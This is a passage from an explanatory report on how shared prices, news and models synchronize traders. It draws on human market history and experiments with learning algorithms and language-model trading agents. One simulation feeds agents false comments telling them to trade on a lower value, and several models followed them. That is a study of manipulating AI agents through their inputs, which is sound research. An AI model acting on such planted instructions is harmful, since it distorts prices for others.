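An experiment can also show the signal to only some of the agents. Suppose half of them see a public signal as precise as their private ones, at r = 0.8. Those who see it know that the other half cannot respond to it, so in the model they give it a weight of 0.625 instead of 0.83. The average weight across all the agents is 0.31. In an experiment published in 2014, Baeriswyl and Cornand compared showing a clear signal to part of the group with showing an ambiguous one to everyone. In theory the two methods can reduce overreaction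 equally well, and the experiment gave no clear reason to prefer either. A price report that only some buyers subscribe to would be a signal of the first kind.

### Attacking a currency

In these games an agent can move a little toward the crowd, but in a run or a speculative attack it has to choose one side or the other. Suppose traders are deciding whether to bet against a currency whose exchange rate a government has fixed. An attack on a very weak currency succeeds even if few traders join, and an attack on a very strong one fails however many join. In between, an attack succeeds only if enough traders join.

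When all the traders can see exactly how weak the currency is, theory allows two outcomes in this middle range. Either they all attack or none do, because each trader does best by doing what the others do. If the traders instead get slightly different private signals, theory allows only one outcome, in which each trader attacks only when its own signal passes a threshold that is the same for all of them. On this theory, public information makes crises harder to predict.

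Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, had people play such a game. Participants could take a safe payment or attack, which earned money only if enough others also attacked. Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, reproduces their results and adds a version played by pairs of Q-learning algorithms. Each algorithm starts with no information about the game. It keeps a running average of the reward from each action in each situation, usually picks the action with the higher average, and sometimes picks one at random.

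In Yang's game, an attack costs 18 and, if it succeeds, pays an amount that changes every round and averages 50. An attack succeeds if both algorithms attack and the amount is above 0, or if the amount is at least 100. Yang ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and let each pair learn until its behaviour settled or it reached a maximum number of rounds.

In the table, a lower threshold means that players attack more readily. The spread measures how much thresholds varied, so thresholds with a low spread are easier for an outsider to predict. The figures for the algorithms come from the version with the most finely graded signals.

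| Players and setting | Threshold, private signals | Threshold, public signal | Spread, private signals | Spread, public signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, safe payment 20, easier attack | 29.7 | 26.7 | 8.3 | 4.1 |
| People, safe payment 20, harder attack | 41.8 | 37.6 | 9.5 | 6.2 |
| People, safe payment 50, easier attack | 55.3 | 52.8 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| People, safe payment 50, harder attack | 57.0 | 53.2 | 9.3 | 5.9 |
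| Algorithms, small signal errors | 35.6 | 35.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms, medium signal errors | 34.1 | 34.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Algorithms, large signal errors | 26.8 | 32.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

People attacked more readily when the information was public, and their thresholds varied a third to a half less. They apparently used the public information as a focal point, which contradicts the prediction that it would make crises harder to foresee. The results also give the damping argument some support, because withholding the public signal made people hold back more, although the effect on the threshold was a modest 2.5 to 4.2 points.

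By contrast, a public signal made the algorithms attack less readily when signal errors were large, and it made their thresholds more variable at every level of error. Yang concludes that regulators face a trade-off, because public information in noisy conditions makes crises among such algorithms rarer but harder to predict.

That conclusion depends heavily on how fast the algorithms learn. With private signals and large errors, the threshold was 26.8 at the learning rate Yang used for the main results, 37.2 at five times that rate, and 63.2 at ten times. Changing the learning rate had a much larger effect than switching from private to public signals. The results show that a public signal can affect machines differently from people, but they are a poor basis for predicting the direction of its effect in a real market.

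Yang also gave the algorithms both kinds of signal at once, with equal accuracy. The algorithms reacted more strongly to the public one, as Morris and Shin's model would predict. With large errors and coarsely graded signals, the reaction to the public signal was about four and a half times as strong. With finely graded signals it was only about a fifth stronger, and with small errors there was almost no difference. Q-learning involves no reasoning about what the other player expects, so the extra weight probably comes from the payoffs. An attack is profitable more often when it follows a signal that the other algorithm also received.

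Yang also claims that market-wide sentiment can sway the algorithms, but the evidence for this is weaker. When the only signal was public noise unrelated to the payoff, the algorithms attacked whatever its value, which means they were ignoring it. Since a successful attack paid 50 on average and cost 18, always attacking was a sensible policy for a pair with no useful information.

The most relevant result for private dealing comes from a version without any signals, in which the payoff from a successful attack stayed the same throughout a session and each algorithm could learn only from its own results. When that payoff was above about 36, nearly all pairs ended up attacking together. By comparison, pairs of people reached the joint attack only about 12% of the time in an experiment by Kim and Palfrey (2023) that Yang cites. Each algorithm's actions changed what the other earned, and therefore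 what the other learned to do, so withholding public information does not stop this feedback loop between two parties.

### Investors that may run

In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues compared Q-learning algorithms with language models in a game about a mutual fund. Each investor decides whether to redeem its shares early or stay invested. Staying becomes less attractive as more others redeem, and more attractive as the fund's investments perform better. As in the currency game, theory allows either everyone to stay or everyone to redeem when that performance is in a middle range.

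When investors could see the fund's exact state, both kinds of AI redeemed if the fund was very weak and stayed if it was very strong. In the middle range, the Q-learning investors all switched from redeeming to staying at nearly the same point, while some language models redeemed and others stayed. Anand and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning and found that identical models with identical prompts had made different predictions about the other investors.

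Copies of one base model therefore don't always act the same way. They can disagree when the decision depends on a guess about others and the prompt offers no basis for that guess. They still agreed whenever the fund's condition was enough to determine the decision. A trained habit of overpaying for fast delivery is probably closer to that case, because the buyer doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do.

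Anand and colleagues then replaced the exact information with slightly different private signals. The language models became more alike, forming similar expectations about the other investors and redeeming close to the threshold that theory predicts. Withholding public information therefore increased synchronization, the opposite of its effect in Morris and Shin's estimation game. This happened because the models had disagreed about which of two possible outcomes to expect, and with private signals only one outcome fits the theory. Private information can make agents act more or less alike, depending on the kind of decision they face.

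When there was a risk that the fund's investment would fail, the Q-learning investors learned to redeem even if the fund was strong and staying would have paid better. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the "hot stove effect" in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a summary for the European Central Bank. Redeeming brought a small but certain return, while staying occasionally brought nothing. Each failure lowered the algorithm's estimate of what staying was worth. After enough failures it rarely stayed, so it had few chances to correct the estimate. The investors redeemed together largely because they had all learned from similar bad luck to avoid staying.

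The language models' limited redemptions are less reassuring than they look, because each model decided only once and did not see others redeem. In a real fund, news of the first redemptions would give models evidence about what others were doing, and those that had stayed invested might then redeem too. The experiment isolates the models' initial disagreement about what others would do, but does not show whether it would persist in a second round.

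It also leaves open how language models would behave in the estimation game. They stayed close to theory in the fund game. If they also followed the chain of best responses further than people do, they would give public signals more weight than the students in Lyon did, and a poor public price would do more damage among AI agents than among people.

### Signals that participants produce themselves

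In all of these games, the experimenter or the computer supplies the signal, and no player's action can change it. Players in several of the experiments got feedback after each round, but the next round started with a new random number. These designs work well for separating the influence of public information from that of private information, but they cannot produce a feedback loop like the one in the flash crash.

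*Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006) brings the theory closer to that case by making the price itself the public signal. In its model, traders buy and sell an asset before they decide whether to attack a currency. They trade on private information, so the asset's price combines what they know into a signal everyone can see. As private information becomes more precise, the precision of the price rises even faster. In the simplest version, doubling the precision of private signals quadruples the precision of the price.

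In this result, the price undoes the stabilizing effect of private signals. On their own, precise private signals leave only one possible outcome. Once a market turns them into a price, traders again share a precise public signal, and both outcomes become possible. A newly published price, such as the subprime index introduced before the 2008 crisis, could have this effect. Unreported private deals would not create such a signal, which is a point in favour of the damping argument, but the traders would also lose the benefit of everyone else's information.

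Outside finance, Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran an experiment in which participants' own choices produced the public signal. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) describes their website, Music Lab, where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands, while the others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group into eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

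Visible counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so. They also made success harder to predict, because a song's rank varied more between worlds. One song came first in one world and 40th in another. The effects were stronger when the site listed songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across the page. The best songs still rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well.

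The download counts created reflexive feedback without a price, because each download raised a count and higher counts prompted more downloads. The experiment also withheld the counts from some visitors, who chose independently and spread their downloads more evenly. Reviews, rankings and sales figures on a marketplace could affect purchasing agents in the same way, even if every price stayed private.

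In herding experiments with a traded asset, buying raises the price, which makes it more expensive to follow the crowd. Music Lab had no such check, because the hundredth download of a song cost no more than the first. A high download count can therefore encourage further downloads more freely than a rising price can encourage further buying.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, varied whose answers people could see. They asked 1,360 people to estimate quantities, such as the number of sweets in a jar, and let them revise their answers twice. In decentralized groups, everyone had the same number of contacts and saw the average of those contacts' answers. In centralized groups, one person was connected to everyone and had much more influence than anyone else. People in a control group saw only their own answers.

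In the decentralized groups, the average answer became more accurate as people revised. Those whose first answers were far off tended to change them more, so the better answers had more influence. In the centralized groups, answers moved toward those of the central person. The average improved if that person's answer was on the same side of it as the correct answer, and got worse otherwise.

People who had contact with only a few others still influenced each other, but the limited contact kept any one person's error from dominating the group. This result fits the example of the wholesaler and its 99 shops, and supports the damping argument only for markets where firms have similar numbers of partners.

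Neither experiment had the same participants react many times in a row. Visitors to Music Lab did not return to respond to counts that their own downloads had raised. Becker and colleagues' participants gave three answers each to questions whose correct answers were fixed in advance. In a market for cartons, by contrast, buyers who overestimate the price may offer more and so push it up.

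## Human markets in which a shared price appeared, failed or never existed

Real markets have the repeated reactions that those two experiments lacked. In a few cases, a shared price appeared, failed for a morning, or never existed. Comparing these cases gives a rough test of what a shared price does, although other things changed at the same time in each one.

### A first common price for subprime risk

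Subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit records, depended on rising house prices, as Gorton (2008) explains in *The Subprime Panic*. A typical loan had a fixed interest rate for two or three years, after which the rate jumped, in his example from 8.64% to 11.62%. This gave borrowers a strong reason to refinance, but a lender would usually agree only if the house had gained value.

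American lenders made about $1.2 trillion of these mortgages in 2005 and 2006 and turned about 80% of them into bonds. Banks pooled many of the bonds again and sold shares of the pools to investors around the world. These investors could not trace their shares back to the original mortgages, and nobody knew where all the risk had ended up. Only the two parties to a deal saw its price. Many people believed that house prices were a bubble, but they bet without knowing what others thought.

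The ABX indices, which began trading on 19 January 2006, gave subprime risk its first common price. An ABX contract works like insurance. The buyer pays a fixed amount each month, and the seller covers losses on a set basket of subprime bonds. The price normally starts at 100 and falls as more people want protection. The indices also made it easy for investors to bet against subprime bonds.

The first indices for the riskier bonds stayed near 100 for much of 2006 and drifted down late in the year. The index launched at the start of 2007 fell steeply at once, and the next one opened below 60. In Gorton's account, this gave investors a public signal and turned their private doubts about subprime bonds into common knowledge.

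The index didn't show who owned the bonds, so lenders began to avoid anyone who might own them. Many of the possible owners were investment vehicles that paid for long-term assets with short-term loans, which they had to keep renewing. Lenders stopped renewing these loans, and by December 2007 the market for them had shrunk by $404 billion, or about a third. Subprime and home equity loans made up only about 2% of the assets of one large group of these vehicles, but lenders couldn't see the portfolios in enough detail to rule out greater exposure.

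In August 2007 the refusal to lend spread to repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a borrower sells a bond and promises to buy it back, so the lender holds the bond as security. Dealer banks use repos to finance the bonds they trade. Lenders began to reject almost any bond made from pooled loans, because they doubted they could sell it if the borrower failed to pay. Without repos, dealers could not finance purchases, so the bonds did become hard to sell. Firms that had to sell anyway got very low prices. Other firms then had to value their own bonds at those prices, which made lenders trust those firms less.

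These last steps form a feedback loop that includes a price. In *The Panic of 2007*, a longer version of the same account, Gorton adds that accountants insisted on market values even when no reliable market prices existed. The resulting write-downs forced firms to sell more assets, and prices fell again.

Gorton's account gives the damping argument some support, because in it people's doubts about subprime stayed separate until they had a common price to watch. But he calls his claim about common knowledge a conjecture. House prices began to fall around the time the first index started trading, so a panic might have followed without one. The index may also have overstated the losses, because worried owners of subprime bonds bought protection, which pushed the index down further. *Information, Liquidity, and the (Ongoing) Panic of 2007* (Gorton 2009) describes how the normal link between the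 index and the bonds broke during the panic, when traders could no longer borrow to profit from price gaps between them.

### Lenders who do not ask questions

Holmstrom (2015), in *Understanding the Role of Debt in the Financial System*, argues that lenders often do better without a precise price. His model is the pawnshop. A pawnbroker who lends $100 on a watch worth between $200 and $400 has no reason to find out its exact value. The owner has no reason to dispute the valuation either, because the owner gets the watch back by repaying the loan. Repo lenders are in a similar position when the bond they hold is clearly worth more than the loan.

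Such lending is quick and cheap when neither side knows much about the bond, because neither has to fear that the other knows more. Publishing details can upset this by giving an advantage to whoever interprets them best. Money market funds used to report the value of their holdings only after a delay, which Holmstrom interprets as a way to keep small losses from setting off a run.

The calm ends when people start to doubt that the security covers the loan. If the watch might be worth only $80, its exact value now matters, and the pawnbroker has no quick way to find it. Holmstrom concludes that everything that makes lending easy in good times "pushes risk into the tail", meaning that trouble becomes rarer but much worse.

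In private trades between August 2006 and January 2008, the prices of highly rated subprime bonds stayed close to a forecasting model's predictions until June 2007. Then two funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns, which held many subprime loans, collapsed, and the prices scattered widely. Public news made people's valuations less alike, but lenders still pulled back together because they could agree that lending against a bond had become dangerous without agreeing on what it was worth.

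Holmstrom also compares two kinds of repo market. In one, lenders dealt directly with borrowers and asked for more security as they grew nervous, which produced a slow run. In the other, a third party stood between them and the required security did not adjust. That market stayed fairly calm until the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, when lenders withdrew its funding entirely. Hiding the early signs of worry delayed the withdrawal and made it more sudden.

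Gorton and Holmstrom agree that lenders panicked because they lacked information, but they differ over how much the ABX indices revealed. The indices for the riskiest bonds were falling from the start of 2007, but those for the safest bonds stayed near 100 until the Bear Stearns funds collapsed. Holmstrom therefore doubts that the indices gave any useful warning. The dates seem to support him, since lenders would probably have panicked before August if a shared price had been enough to set off the panic. The falling indices may still have made lenders quicker to believe the worst when the funds failed.

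Many regulators preferred the explanation that lenders had stopped checking borrowers carefully because they sold the loans on. Gorton replies that lenders and banks kept a great deal of the risk. Merrill Lynch alone lost about $3.2 billion on American subprime assets in 2007, and 80 subprime lenders left the business. These losses show that the firms were exposed, but not that they had judged the loans well, because a lender that sells most of its loans can be careless and still lose money on the rest.

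Borrowing rules are another possible explanation. The investment vehicles had to revalue their assets daily or weekly and reduce their debts if the values fell too far. Forced sales could then lower prices for every other vehicle, as in the fire-sale models. Holmstrom accepts that such effects add to a panic once it has started, and says it is then hard to tell which effect is causing the others.

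### Publishing the price of corporate bonds

Corporate bonds allow a cleaner comparison because their prices became public in phases. American dealers traded the bonds privately, and until 2002 their customers could not see what others had paid. That July, a reporting system called TRACE began to publish the price and size of trades, starting with large, highly rated bonds and reaching riskier, rarely traded ones by 2005. *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design* (Asquith, Covert and Pathak, 2013) compares bonds whose trades had just become public with bonds whose status had not changed.

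Prices for the same bond on the same day became more alike. In the final phase, which covered mostly risky bonds, they varied 24.7% less. A customer who was about to overpay could now check what others had paid, which the biscuit maker's agent could not do. But trading in those bonds also fell by 41.3%. One plausible reason is that dealers earned less from each trade and became less willing to hold bonds that were hard to resell.

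The study measured how far prices differed and how much people traded, so it cannot give a value for loop gain. Still, thousands of bonds gained a shared price without this causing anything like the panic of 2007. Many of the owners were insurers and pension funds, which did not need overnight loans to hold their bonds.

### The morning of 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, American share traders lost prices that they relied on. Chinese shares had fallen more than 8% overnight, and a wave of sell orders arrived before trading began in New York. Many shares opened late. Others rose or fell so far that they triggered automatic five-minute halts, which had replaced the pauses regulators introduced after the 2010 crash. In the research note *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015*, SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds.

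Exchange-traded funds were affected most. Such a fund holds a basket of shares and trades like a share. If its price drops below the value of the basket, arbitrageurs normally buy the fund and sell the shares, which closes the gap. That morning they had no current price for many of the shares and could not be sure of selling them. Some offered very little for the funds and others did not bid, while automatic sell orders kept arriving. One large S&P 500 fund briefly traded about a quarter below its previous close, while SPY, which tracks the same index, fell less than a tenth. Most prices recovered later that morning.

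In 2010 a single pause stopped all trading in the E-mini. In 2015, when trading in a share was halted, people could still trade funds that contained it but had to guess the share's value. Losing part of a network of prices therefore made errors larger. Traders had built their funds and standing orders on the assumption that prices would always be available, so losing them was different from never having had them. Agents that bargain privately over cartons would face a similar problem if their contracts tied the price to a published index of paper prices and the publisher suspended it.

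### A run on deposits that had no price

Bank deposits have never had a market price. A customer with $1 million at a failing bank sees the same balance as one at a sound bank until the failing bank stops paying. If the lack of a shared price dampened feedback in every kind of trouble, deposits should be fairly safe from it.

Silicon Valley Bank, which served many technology start-ups, collapsed on 10 March 2023. Depositors had withdrawn $42 billion in a single day, according to Axios' *Twitter fueled run on Silicon Valley Bank, new paper finds* (2023), and some well-known customers had voiced alarm on Twitter. Every withdrawal left less cash for those who stayed. As with the downloads in Music Lab, no price changed to slow the withdrawals, because the bank paid depositors the same amount for each dollar they withdrew, early or late.

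The bank's shares did have a public price. Cookson and Schiller (2023), in *Twitter played a role in the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank*, report that tweets using its stock ticker jumped at about 9 a.m. on 9 March, roughly two and a half hours before tweets using its name did. The first people to discuss the trouble were probably watching the shares. Silicon Valley Bank is therefore a poor example of a run without any shared price, although it does show that people can run from something that has no shared price itself.

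The case for blaming social media comes mainly from other banks. Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, measured how much attention American banks had received on Twitter before the run. In the latest version, banks with high exposure lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run period. A June 2023 version put the figure at 6.6 points for the most exposed third. Exposed banks that already had a high risk of a run also lost more deposits in that quarter.

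During the run, heavy Twitter attention over four hours predicted further losses in a bank's share price, especially if the bank was already vulnerable. Attention mattered more than tone, since negative tweets did not make the other risks worse. Widely shared tweets had a stronger effect, which fits Morris and Shin's point that people give extra weight to information they know others have seen.

However, the hourly results concern shares and the deposit results cover a whole quarter, so neither can show whether a particular tweet led to a withdrawal or whether both followed the same news. Twitter users also did not discuss banks at random. A bank that people often discuss online may have customers who follow financial news closely and also talk to one another in private. Cookson and colleagues report that other characteristics of banks or markets do not explain their results, but they could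 control only for what they could measure.

The evidence supports the claim that public attention made weak banks more fragile, but it can't establish that Silicon Valley Bank would have survived without Twitter. The bank had lost money on its assets, and many of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so those depositors had good reason to withdraw their money once they doubted the bank.

Gam, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times*, looked for the same effect between 2009 and 2022, before the run. They sorted banks into three groups by the number of tweets that mentioned their parent companies in the previous two quarters. Compared with those in the least discussed group, non-core deposits, which are less stable, responded 41% more strongly to reported profits in the middle group and 74% more strongly in the most discussed group. The difference appeared only when profits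 were worse than normal. Core deposits, such as ordinary accounts, hardly reacted.

Gam and colleagues also tried to rule out that Twitter simply spread information about profits faster. The effect persisted among banks whose finances were already easy to follow, and it was stronger among banks that would have trouble raising cash quickly, where depositors have the most reason to fear each other's withdrawals. After Twitter doubled the maximum length of a tweet in November 2017, banks that had received little attention got more, and their non-core deposits became more sensitive to profits. This is better evidence of causation than a comparison of banks that get a lot of attention with banks that get little, but quarterly data still can't trace feedback from one withdrawal to the next.

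### Rumours in 1907

Rumours set off bank runs in October 1907, as some people say Twitter did in later ones. Otto Heinze, a New York broker, tried to buy enough shares in the United Copper Company to force people who had bet against it to buy from him at a high price. He failed on 16 October. Rumours then spread that certain banks and trust companies, which were loosely regulated rivals of banks, had financed him, and depositors ran on institutions with ties to the Heinze family. When the Knickerbocker Trust Company closed on 22 October, depositors began withdrawing their money from other trust companies too. They could see the runs but could not check which institutions had lent to Heinze.

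*Liquidity Crises in Opaque Markets* (Fohlin and Gehrig, 2025) uses daily records for every share on the New York Stock Exchange from 1905 to 1910 to measure how the panic affected the gap between a share's buying and selling prices. Dealers widen this gap when they fear that the person they are trading with knows more than they do. The gap rose to 3% of the share price in October, from a normal level that the paper gives as 0.8% in one place and 0.5% in another. It stayed high until March 1908, long after emergency loans had steadied the banks.

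The increases were more than six times as large for shares in mining companies, which disclosed little, as for shares in railroads, which published detailed accounts. *Rumors and Runs in Opaque Markets*, an earlier version of the study by Gehrig, Fohlin and Haas, identified the risk of trading with better-informed people as the largest part of the problem.

All these shares had public prices throughout, so the study compares companies that investors could evaluate with companies they could not. It provides little evidence about how markets with a price differ from markets without one. A visible price did not calm investors who could not tell what the price was based on. Mining companies also differed from railroads in more than their accounts, since copper was already in decline and mining shares may simply have become riskier.

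Some of the feedback ran through the public prices. When share prices fell, lenders demanded money from investors who had bought on credit, and those investors had to sell more shares to pay. Rumours seem to have mattered less beyond New York. *The Transmission of the Financial Crisis in 1907* describes only minor effects on the rest of the country until 26 October, when the New York Clearing House, an association of banks, stopped its members from converting deposits into cash. That decision affected every depositor at once, including those who had never heard of Heinze.

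The Clearing House also had a remedy that combined secrecy with a shared price. In earlier panics, clearing houses had stopped publishing figures for individual banks and issued certificates jointly backed by all their members, so depositors no longer needed to know which bank was weak. The certificates traded at a discount at first. When the discount disappeared, people took it as a sign that the banks as a whole were sound, and normal payments resumed. So a shared price can help end a run as well as start one, at least if it measures something people can rely on.

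### Who gains by leaving first

In the runs of 1907, 2007 and 2023, people withdrew money they had lent on short terms to institutions that could not quickly recover it. Those who withdrew early were paid in full, while those who waited risked losing money. Owners of corporate bonds had no comparable reason to hurry, and they did not run before or after TRACE began publishing bond prices. In these cases, short-term debt is a better guide to where runs occurred than whether a shared price existed. However, the sample is small and probably overrepresents crises, because few historians study private markets in which nothing went wrong.

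Leverage (investing with borrowed money) makes the comparison harder still, because a shared price does far more damage where falling prices force borrowers to sell than where people can wait, as the carton buyers can.

Human fear is the most important confounder in a comparison with AI agents, and it is hard to measure. People in 1907 crowded into the streets for news, and depositors in 2023 read one another's alarm on their phones. AI agents may not feel such fear. But Gorton regards the lenders' fears in 2007 as rational, and Gam and colleagues found the effect they studied in years without a banking crisis. Even a calm depositor does better by withdrawing first if he expects others to withdraw, and an agent that manages a firm's cash could reach the same conclusion.

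The same incentive can arise in the carton trade. Suppose a packaging firm has taken advance payments from 200 buyers but can refund only the first 50 that ask, and a rumour spreads that it is close to bankruptcy. Each buyer's agent negotiated privately and has never seen what the others paid, but it still has a strong reason to ask for its money immediately. The refunds then drain the firm's cash and leave it close to bankruptcy, even if the rumour was false at first.

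## Trading simulations with language-model agents that share a price, news or a model

Human fear may partly explain the events of 1907, 2007 and 2023. Simulations with language-model agents leave out that fear and let researchers choose what the agents share. A shared price can cause a crash like the one in 2010 only if traders sell more when the price falls, so it matters whether language models do this.

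### Following the crowd

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026) repeated a herding experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and its price starts at 50. Each participant can receive a private signal that is right 70% of the time. A computer picks one participant at a time to buy, sell or pass, and everyone sees the choice. A computerized market maker then sets a new price by estimating the asset's value from the trades so far.

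Before each trade, every participant says what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one, which shows whether the signal affects their decision. A participant who would buy after either signal when most others have bought is herding.

Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro, which all date from 2024 or early 2025 and are now outdated. They ran each model separately and averaged the results.

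In the basic version, the market maker knows that every trader has a signal, so the price already reflects what earlier trades revealed. Participants then do best by buying on a good signal and selling on a bad one. The models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. The professionals herded in an estimated 5% of decisions, and the models never did.

In 9% of decisions, the models instead traded against the crowd regardless of their signal. Their written explanations suggest that they did so because they ignored what earlier trades revealed. Nearly two-thirds of the explanations based the asset's value on the signal alone, at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one. An agent that reasons this way sells once the price passes 70, even if its own signal is good. This mistake pushes the price back toward the middle, whereas a crash needs traders who push it further away.

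In another version, the market maker assumes that most trades are uninformed, so it moves the price too little and following the crowd is sometimes profitable. In one market, four participants had bought and only one had sold, but the price was still 62. A participant with a bad signal should have valued the asset at 83 and bought it, because so many others had apparently received good news. Claude 3.7 valued it at 30 and chose to sell. In this version, herding would have been profitable in 37% of decisions, but none of the models herded.

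Hansen and Lee also ran a version in which the price stayed at 50 but the models could still see earlier trades. The models followed their own signals in more than 99% of decisions and, as in the basic version, never herded. If anything, the moving price in the basic version steadied trading, because the models could trade against it.

But firms probably wouldn't let their agents keep missing profitable trades. When Hansen and Lee added a line to the prompt about when herding was profitable, the models herded in 47% of decisions with the slow-moving price and 44% with the frozen one.

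This herding seems to have reinforced itself. When Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 ignored the crowd, herding would have been profitable in 34% of their decisions. When the prompt encouraged them to follow the crowd, this rose to 59% for Claude 3.5 and 56% for Llama 3. Nova Pro mostly kept to its own signals even then, and its figure stayed at 34%. Hansen and Lee used the same random draws in every experiment, so the difference probably came from the agents' own trades. Each trade that followed the crowd made the public record more one-sided, which gave the next agent more reason to follow. The price was frozen, so this reflexive feedback ran through the record of trades, much as it ran through download counts in Music Lab.

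Hansen and Lee then simulated longer markets of 100 trades, using the decision frequencies from the experiments. With agents that herded when it paid, three-quarters of the runs ended within 0.13 of the asset's true value, but the worst ended 99.99 away. In a few such runs, the first traders had received wrong signals and the rest had followed them. These rare but complete failures resemble those in Watts's networks.

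### Bubbles and extrapolation

The agents in the herding experiment each traded one unit with a market maker. In *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), the agents' own orders set the price, in a type of market known to produce bubbles when people trade in it.

Each agent started with four shares and 100 units of cash. In each of 30 periods, a share paid either 0.4 or 1, with equal probability, and cash earned 5% interest. At the end, agents could redeem each share for 14. Since the average payment of 0.7 is 5% of 14, a share was worth 14 throughout, and a price well above that was a bubble. All agents submitted their orders at the same time, and the combined orders determined a single price.

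Each market contained 20 copies of a single model. The six models, all outdated, were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok-2 and Mistral Large 24.11. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, the price was typically within 1 of the true value. With Grok-2, it was off by about 4, in a bubble followed by a crash. With GPT-3.5, it was off by about 5 and kept climbing. Gemini 1.5 Pro's price dropped well below 14 before recovering. By the same measure, the average price in 19 markets of human traders was off by about 21, more than the share was worth.

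The human traders and the models had the same kind of shared price and nearly identical instructions, so a shared price that traders' own orders move is not enough to produce a bubble. Traders also have to respond to a rise by expecting or paying more, which corresponds to a high g in the linear model. GPT-3.5 fits this description because it kept forecasting prices above those that followed.

Henning and colleagues also ran three markets that each mixed six models, with four copies of each model. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, but the third produced a bubble like those in the human markets, though with a lower peak. A mix of models can therefore still produce a bubble, but three markets are too few to show how often.

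Language models may be less steady elsewhere than they were in these experiments. Both experiments gave the agents enough information to calculate a value, and the better models mostly relied on that calculation. An agent buying cartons would have no such formula and would have to rely more on recent prices. Chen and colleagues (2024), whom Kohli cites, found that language models' forecasts of returns extrapolated recent returns about three times as strongly as human forecasts did. If agents trade on such forecasts, a price rise leads them to buy, which raises the price further.

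Hansen and Lee describe two other studies of how models form expectations about prices. In *Can Generative AI Agents Behave Like Humans?* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes conclude that the models' expectations are not strictly rational and that their answers vary less than people's. In *AI Expectations and Market Stability*, Muntoni (2025) found that models produced steadier prices than people did, and closer to the true value, but that this depended on the prompt and the models' randomness settings. A firm could therefore unintentionally change how strongly its agent reacts to a price by rewriting the prompt.

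### The same news

Agents can also make similar trades because they read the same things. In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song studied trading agents that look up documents before they act, and varied the share of documents the agents had in common from none to all. The market data were identical in every condition, and the agents could not communicate.

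As the agents' documents came to overlap, the average correlation between two agents' actions rose from 0.04 to 0.41. For a thousand agents, that lowers the effective number of independent agents from about 24 to 2.4. Average profits did not systematically improve, so the shared documents apparently did not make the agents act alike by leading them to better trades.

The agents shared a price in every condition, including the one in which they acted almost independently, so the shared price alone did little to synchronize them in this experiment. Shared documents did much more, and they could have the same effect without a public price, as with the carton buyers who all read about the paper-mill fire.

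Song calls this herding, although the agents could not see each other's actions and so weren't following one another. There was probably no feedback either, because Song backtested the agents on recorded minute-by-minute cryptocurrency prices, which orders in a backtest do not normally change. The agents' combined positions swung more widely when their documents overlapped. In a live market, those wider swings would move the price further, and the agents would then react to the new price, but a backtest cannot show how.

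*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* simulates a market in which orders do move the price. Each run mixed copies of one model with programs that traded at random. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.0 is outdated. The two Claude models are more recent than any in the herding and bubble experiments, though newer Claude models have since been released. The agents saw the price, their own holdings and an imperfect estimate of the asset's value. That value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90.

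With sound information, the average gap between the price and the true value shrank as language models replaced the random traders. The models bought when the asset was underpriced and sold when it was overpriced, and those that traded most strongly on the gap left the smallest pricing errors. The shared price produced corrective feedback because a wrong price gave every agent a reason to trade it back toward the true value. According to the paper, the models also amplified instability at its peaks, so the improvement in the average may not extend to the worst moments.

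The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high and telling the agents to trade on a lower figure. With only language models trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. Every order moved the price toward the true value when the comments were neutral, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so when the comments were false. Sonnet did worst even though it scores highest of the three on general tests.

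This was a severe test, since the comments told the agents what to do as well as what to believe. It also doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because the agents in the neutral condition also shared a set of comments, though one that didn't point consistently in one direction. Measuring how much damage came from everyone making the same mistake would have required a condition in which some agents read that the estimate was too high and others that it was too low. Song varied how much the agents shared but probably didn't let their orders move the price. Combining the two designs would show whether shared news becomes more harmful when agents also react to the resulting price.

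The public price may even have limited the damage. An agent that believes the true value is 27% lower should stop selling once the price has fallen that far, and buy if it falls further. In principle, the price then settles near that mistaken value instead of collapsing. In private deals, agents that believed the same false report would make the same error, but no public price would reflect their combined orders and show that the correction had already happened.

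### The same model

The false comments misled three different models, so shared news can synchronize agents built on different base models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* also measured how similarly different models respond without false comments. Seven models responded to 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers removed the part of each model's response explained by the gap between price and value, then correlated the remainder across models.

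Models with higher scores on general tests agreed more with one another. Two models from the same company did not agree significantly more than two from different companies. The researchers conclude that buying models from more companies does not address the main source of correlation.

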